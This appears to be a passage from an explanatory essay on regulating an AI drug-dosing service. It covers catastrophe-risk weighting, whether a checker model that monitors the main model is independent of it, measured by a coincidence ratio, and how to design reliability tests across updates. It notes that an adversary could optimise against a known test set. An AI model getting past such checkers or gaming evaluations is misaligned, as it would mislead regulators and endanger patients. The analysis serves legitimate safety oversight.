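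*Attitudes Toward Catastrophe* (Rheinberger and Treich, 2016) describes another argument, from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who compared a one-in-a-million chance of 200 million deaths with the certainty of 200 deaths. The expected number of deaths is the same, but Sunstein considered the first far worse because 200 million deaths would be about two thirds of the American population. His argument is persuasive for a disaster from which a society might never recover, but it has little bearing on 100 wrong doses.

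People can also react more strongly to one event that kills many than to the same number of deaths spread over a longer period. In *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks*, Bodemer, Ruggeri and Galesic question whether that reaction is a bias. Yet when researchers ask people to choose between policies, most do not want to give large accidents extra weight. In a survey about the London Underground, 20% of 222 people agreed that 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67% thought the separate accidents were worse. Rheinberger's study of road accidents implies that people would give 100 deaths in one accident the same weight as about 48 deaths in separate accidents.

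Most of the studies that Rheinberger and Treich reviewed had similar results, with some exceptions. A group of 22 senior French officials strongly preferred to avoid large accidents, as did people in a study that included nuclear power. The wording of a question can also reverse the answer. In a well-known problem about a disease expected to kill 600 people, 78% chose to gamble on saving everyone when the options were described in terms of deaths, but 72% chose the certain result when the options were described in terms of lives saved. Participants in the road study regarded rare large accidents as chance events for which planners were less responsible. A bad software update is not a chance event in that sense, so people might judge it more harshly.

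Avoiding large accidents can conflict with fairness. In one experiment, 53 people chose how to share a scarce serum among 100 islanders. They could give everyone a 10% chance of dying, or give half the islanders a 5% chance and the other half 15%. Both plans lead to ten deaths on average, but the unequal one makes a very high death toll slightly less likely. All but one chose the equal plan. A dosing service could likewise avoid bad years if its errors always fell on the same small group of patients, but this would be unfair to them.

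Evans and Verlander (1997) argue in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* that limit lines can also give unreasonable and inconsistent results, and that regulators should minimise average harm instead. For example, under the line with $\alpha = 1$ through HSE's point, a plant whose only possible accident kills 50 people once in 4,900 years fails because it is just over the line. A plant just under the line for every size of accident from one death to 50 passes, although it kills more than four times as many people on average.

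For the dosing service, these arguments support counting each error equally and adding a separate limit on errors that occur together. If 100 errors a year occurred independently, five would fall on the same day less than once in 250 years. Five in a day would almost certainly mean a shared fault, and the rule could require the service to send every prescription to a pharmacist until the developer found the fault. The regulator would not have to decide how much worse simultaneous harm is than the same harm spread over time. But the rule would work only if hospitals noticed errors quickly, and some wrong doses are discovered weeks later.

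### A better checker or a less similar one

Many checkers, unlike the one in this service, only read the main model's answer and approve or query it. A plausible wrong answer can easily mislead them, so the main model has to be much more accurate. Suppose the developer has cut the main model's serious errors from 20,000 a year to 300 and now wants to use this simpler kind of checker.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) proposes a way to compare such checkers in software security, where one model writes code and another looks for flaws in it. The tester divides the rate at which the checker misses the main model's errors by the rate at which it misses errors from other sources. The result is a form of coincidence ratio, and a value of 1 means the checker misses both kinds of error equally often.

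| Checker | Misses of errors planted by pharmacists | Ratio | Misses of the main model's errors | Uncaught errors a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, related to the main model | 10% | 4 | 40% | 120 |
| Weaker, unrelated | 25% | 1.2 | 30% | 90 |

The limit of 100 rules out the more capable checker, but the unrelated checker that replaces it misses two and a half times as many planted errors. If an update changed the kinds of error the main model makes, the unrelated checker might also catch fewer of them than the capable one would. A weaker checker may query more correct doses, too. Querying an extra 1% of prescriptions would give pharmacists 100,000 more cases a year, or 5,000 hours of work at three minutes each.

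A more independent checker can still let more errors through if it is less accurate. At a ratio of 1.2, the unrelated checker lets fewer errors through than the related one only if it misses fewer than a third of planted errors. A checker that missed half of them would let 150 errors through, even with a perfect ratio of 1. A regulator that capped the ratio at 2 would approve that checker and reject the related one, which lets 120 through.

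Ghanem recommends measuring the ratio separately for each type of fault, which can reveal a better option than either checker. Suppose 200 of the main model's yearly errors are in arithmetic and 100 involve dangerous drug combinations. The related checker misses 10% of planted errors of each type. It misses 20 of the main model's arithmetic errors, a ratio of 1, but all 100 of the drug combinations, a ratio of 10. The developer could keep this checker and add a conventional program that looks up known drug combinations. If the program caught 90 of the 100, only 30 errors a year would get through. Ghanem also favours conventional analysis tools where they exist, because they do not share a language model's blind spots for the faults they cover.

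The ratio is hard to measure precisely when the main model rarely makes errors. To find 30 of its errors, experts would have to judge about a million prescriptions. If the checker missed 12 of the 30, the 95% interval for the ratio would run from about 2.3 to 5.9, even if the 10% figure for planted errors were exact. Dividing the 30 errors by type would make the result even less certain. Ghanem asks testers to report these intervals but has not tried the method in an experiment.

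Ghanem leaves the acceptable ratio to an "accountable owner", a named person who answers for the system and is independent of the team that builds or runs it. This makes sense for the ratio because the right value depends on how accurate the models are. But the owner should not also decide how many patients the service may harm, because the patients bear that risk and the company receives the income. Ghanem also reserves the highest level of autonomy for cases where, among other conditions, the ratio is about 1. A ratio of 1 would be ten times stricter than the harm limit requires for two models that each fail on 0.1% of cases, but not strict enough for two that each fail on 0.4%.

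Enforcing the limit can cause harm. If pharmacists working without the service would make 300 serious errors a year on the same prescriptions, withdrawing the related pair would replace 120 errors with 300. HSE's framework lets a dangerous activity continue for exceptional reasons, and an AI regulator would need a similar exception, with a deadline for finding a better checker.

### When a safe service fails its test

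In the original pair, each model works out its own dose and fails on 0.2% of cases. If their failures were independent, the joint failure rate would be 4 in a million, or 40 uncaught errors a year, well within the limit. By the rule of three, a test of 300,000 cases with no joint failures would show with 95% confidence that the rate is within the limit. But the pair would average 1.2 joint failures in a test of that size, so it would have only a 30% chance of having none.

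A larger test can allow some failures and still give the regulator the same confidence. With about 1.3 million cases, the pair can fail together up to seven times and still pass.

| True number of uncaught errors a year | Chance of no joint failures in 300,000 cases | Chance of seven or fewer in 1.3 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 74% | Over 99% |
| 40 | 30% | 84% |
| 80 | 9% | 18% |
| 100 (the limit) | 5% | 5% |
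| 200 | 0.2% | Under 0.01% |

Both tests protect patients equally well from a pair at the limit, but the larger one is much less likely to fail a good service. A pair with 80 uncaught errors a year would still usually fail the larger test, so a developer who wants to pass reliably has to do much better than the limit. The pair with 40 uncaught errors a year would need a test of about 2.1 million cases, with 13 failures allowed, to have a 95% chance of passing.

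The regulator should set the size of the test and the number of failures allowed before testing begins. Otherwise, a developer could add cases after each failure and stop as soon as the total looked good enough, which would give a pair at the limit more than a 5% chance of passing. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that each extra failure means significantly more testing. In this example, each one adds about 130,000 to 175,000 cases. They also found that in some situations where test cases may not be independent, a clean record gives less confidence than a record with a few failures. One likely reason is that a test made up of many near-identical cases could also produce a clean record.

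The service handles 1.3 million prescriptions in about seven weeks, but experts would need about 110,000 hours to work out the correct doses, at five minutes per prescription.

### When every update restarts the count

Test results apply only to the version tested. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) says that data from earlier versions probably can't be used for machine-learning components, because nobody can explain well enough how such components work.

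If updates change the pair eight times a year, as in the earlier example, a full test each time would take 10.5 million cases a year, which is more than the number of patient cases the service handles. The pair with 40 uncaught errors a year would have a 24% chance of passing all eight tests. With the smaller test, even a pair with ten uncaught errors a year would have a 9% chance of passing all eight.

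Developers would like to carry some of the old evidence forward. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) presents a cautious way to do this when the conditions change but the system does not. In its example, a self-driving car has been tested in winter, and the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous. A thousand winter scenarios without a failure then replace only about 120 summer ones. Further winter evidence adds less and less, because the remaining doubt is whether summer is as safe.

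Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to future work. If the same ratio applied to the dosing service, 1.3 million old cases would replace about 160,000 new ones, shortening the test by roughly an eighth. The ratio could easily be worse, because the effects of retraining are hard to predict.

Reusing the questions would save more than reusing the results. The correct dose for a prescription does not depend on which model answers, so once experts have judged 1.3 million cases, the developer can run every new version on them for little more than the cost of computing. That would make it practical to follow Ghanem's advice to measure again after every change of model, supplier or fine-tuning.

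However, Ghanem warns that an adversary who learns the test set can optimise against it, and recommends keeping the set confidential and rotating it. If the regulator replaced a quarter of the cases before each of the eight tests, experts would have to judge about 2.6 million new prescriptions a year, which would take about 220,000 hours. Combining the updates into two a year would cut the time to about 55,000 hours.

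The regulator would also have to record every attempt. A pair exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing one test, but a developer who tried eight times with new cases would have a 34% chance of passing at least once. If the developer reported only the successful attempt, the result would appear to give 95% confidence.
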